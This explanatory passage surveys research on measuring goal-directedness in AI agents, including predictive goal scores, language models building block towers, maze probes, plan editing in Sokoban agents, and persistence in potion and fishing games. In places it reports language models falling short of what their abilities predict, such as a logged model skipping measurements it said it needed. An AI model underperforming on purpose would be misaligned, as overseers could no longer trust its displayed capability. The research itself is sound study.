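Kenton and colleagues' definition handles this case well. If we now give the point for "left, left, left, eat" instead, A will keep going right even after many unrewarded attempts. The invented reward describes A's behavior but doesn't influence it. The drawback of this test is that someone has to change the world and give the system a chance to adapt.

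MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their maximum-entropy measure can be written as:

score = highest average, over model policies for the goal, of the sum over decisions of [ln(probability the model policy gives the agent's action) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

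The model policies represent agents of every skill level. For each possible level of success, the measure uses the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and skill. The second logarithm subtracts what random guessing would achieve.

In a simpler version of the mouse example, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and there is no ice. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best model policy. The average log probability of that policy's predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish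 between seeking a result and avoiding it.

Applying the formula to a third mouse, which always goes right, shows what the measure can and can't detect.

| Mouse | Cheese on either side equally often | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

When the cheese's position varies, the cheese goal predicts the third mouse's direction no better than a coin toss, but when the cheese is always on the right, this mouse is indistinguishable from one that seeks cheese, just as policy A was in training. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations it covers. They suggest combining it with Kenton and colleagues' approach by applying it to deliberately changed situations, but leave this for future work.

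Contrived rewards can also inflate the score. If the goal can concern the agent's own actions, any policy that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. With this restriction, the measure can't assess a language model's goals for its own text, since the text is its action. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, because a fixed sequence of moves that always ends in cell 7 fits the goal of reaching cell 7 very well until the starting position changes.

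Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing that goal than success at a difficult one, because more policies achieve the easy goal. In a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, the score for the true goal fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, although the agent's policy was always optimal. A narrower goal, reaching only the nearest target squares, still predicted the agent's behaviour well.

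### Measuring an agent against its own abilities

A clumsy mouse that does its best to reach the cheese will score lower than a skilful one. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by using their tests on the parts of each task to score a language model relative to its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score predicted from abilities − random score)

In one task, a model can take any number of noisy measurements of three to five blocks, then must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. To predict its score, the researchers first record its errors when it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17 cm and the model's average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness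 is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1. Ranking the models by success gave a different order. On a task that required planning and building two towers of nearly equal height despite random disturbances, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower when instructed to, but did no better than the others when building was part of the larger task.

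In one log, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the predicted level. The length of the larger tasks didn't explain the shortfall.

A low score still has several possible explanations. The model may not understand how the parts fit together, although, judging by the logs, these models nearly always did. It may also be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which developers may train models to do. A high score doesn't rule out a routine, since policy A would score 1 in its training corridor, where it gets everything its abilities allow.

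### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied an agent's task and also examined the inside of its network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a maze and had it walk to a goal square one step at a time. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped start and goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which counts against a simple preference for certain directions.

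They then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Fetching a key can require moving away from the goal, so a policy of always stepping closer would not have been enough.

With the door gone, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. With about 100 runs of each version, that difference could easily be chance.

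Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games. The explanation of keys and doors in the instructions may also have encouraged this. The useless key is a little like the volleyball beside the goose's nest, because it has the features of something worth fetching. But the route with the key took no extra steps, so choosing it is weaker evidence of a mistake than the detours in the maze without a door.

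A model might also make a wrong move because it has misread the map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It often misplaced the agent and the goal, but usually by no more than two squares. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the probe's map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right on that map.

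This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. However, a move can be right on an inaccurate map by coincidence, especially in an open maze, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. A useful control would be to calculate how many of the errors would count as correct moves on a map with random mistakes of the same size.

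### Reading a plan and changing it

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's future moves. Using activity from just before the model began to reason, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Using activity from after the reasoning, it was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting all five.

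Reading future actions from a network's activity is weak evidence that the network plans. The Brute replays a memorised Atari game, so anyone who knows its place in the sequence can predict its next thousand moves. A probe can also compute something that the network does not. If the activity contains the positions of an agent and its food, a powerful enough probe can compute the path between them, even if the agent chooses each step only when it gets there. Arghal and colleagues limited this risk by comparing probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the maze themselves, the larger ones should have been consistently better, but they were not.

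A stronger test changes the supposed plan and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by copying in activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect, so the experiment didn't show that the model used the map there.

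The same caution applies to *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute. Its agents search for food and water in a large simulated landscape while avoiding predators. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and after each death the agent starts again in a new landscape. Each agent is a recurrent network that learned by trial and error. Its training included tracking its own position, but not planning or predicting what would happen in the world.

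In a new landscape, these agents first looped out from the starting point and back, then moved more directly between the food patches they had found. They preferred patches that they had visited recently or that had provided more food. A memorised route could not work in a landscape the agents had never seen, so this behaviour is good evidence that they used what they had learned there.

The evidence for planning is weaker. A decoder accurately predicted an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues take as a strong sign of a plan. But they also note that planning is hard to distinguish from other strategies by behaviour, because an agent walking towards food might be deciding moment by moment. Such an agent could be just as predictable if its network recorded its position and the patch it was approaching. An experimenter could test whether the predicted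 path guides the agent by altering the part of the activity that encodes the path, leaving its memory of the patches intact, and seeing where the agent goes.

### Rerouting a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did make such an alteration in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is a recurrent network that performs three rounds of computation before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

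Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained simple probes to read two predictions for each square: the direction from which the character would next step onto it, and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, so the network was using the time to improve them.

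The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added a signal for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and a signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they added random signals of similar strength.

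| Layer altered | Character's route: plan signal | Character's route: random signal | Box's route: plan signal | Box's route: random signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The signals blocked one route and pointed to the start of another, but the agent had to choose the rest of the route itself. This makes the result much stronger evidence than a single changed move would be. The control figures are rough because the success rate varied widely between random signals. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

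An agent may still be running a routine even if editing its plan changes its behaviour. If we rewrote the list of actions that policy A replays, A would replay the new list in the same way. The Sokoban agent differs from A because it forms its plans for each new puzzle. Bush and colleagues also show examples of it revising them, such as when a wall appears or an obvious route turns out to be blocked.

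How the network chooses between plans is less certain. Bush and colleagues think it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and drops routes that won't work. Their evidence is mostly a series of examples. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) confirms that changing the plan for the boxes changes where they go, but it reports only very limited evidence of a search, and no mechanism that compares alternative plans. Sokoban networks therefore seem to act on plans, but the claim that they evaluate those plans needs more support.

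### Sticking to a goal or sticking to an action

An agent may persist because it is pursuing a goal or because it is following a routine. If the usual door is locked, a person determined to get inside will try a window, while a person following a routine will keep turning the handle. Both may carry on after there is no longer any reason to go in, so outcome devaluation alone can fail to distinguish stubborn pursuit of a goal from habit. Policy C in the corridor, for example, fetched worthless food, but it would have fetched that food from any cell.

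Everitt and colleagues tested whether models persist with a goal by having them build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through. A model could give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more readily also scored higher on the measure of goal-directedness.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and then tried to guess its recipe. People often kept the same goal and varied their actions, staying with one potion while systematically trying possible recipes. No model did this to the same extent.

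GPT-5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, but it mostly repeated recipes that worked and succeeded in 87% of rounds. This is a sensible way to succeed as often as possible, although the model learned few other recipes. GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as the human players had, tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, and succeeded in 27% of rounds. Counting only how often each model chose the same potion again would have made the two look similar.

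In a second game, which Holton and colleagues had designed for people, players filled fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net could hold only one kind of animal. Every round offered the player a certain number of each, and switching kinds meant losing everything already in the net. The offers sometimes changed so much that it was worth starting again.

The researchers measured a player's indifference point, which is how much better the alternative had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of 0, and a positive number means the player stays too long.

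| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People held on to their goals for too long, and GPT-5 held on even longer. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, gave up too early and filled about half as many nets. Qwen3 32B had nearly the same indifference point as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, but the original data were public, so they may have been in its training data.

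Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it rarely switched animals. It did so in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The game listed the offers in a new order every round, so the model had to find its chosen animal each time and couldn't just pick the same place in the list. This looks more like excessive commitment to a goal than repetition of an action, but the model could also have been following a word, such as "crab", without regard to what the crabs were for. Giving each animal a new code name every round would help distinguish these explanations, because the model would then have to work out which name now served its goal.
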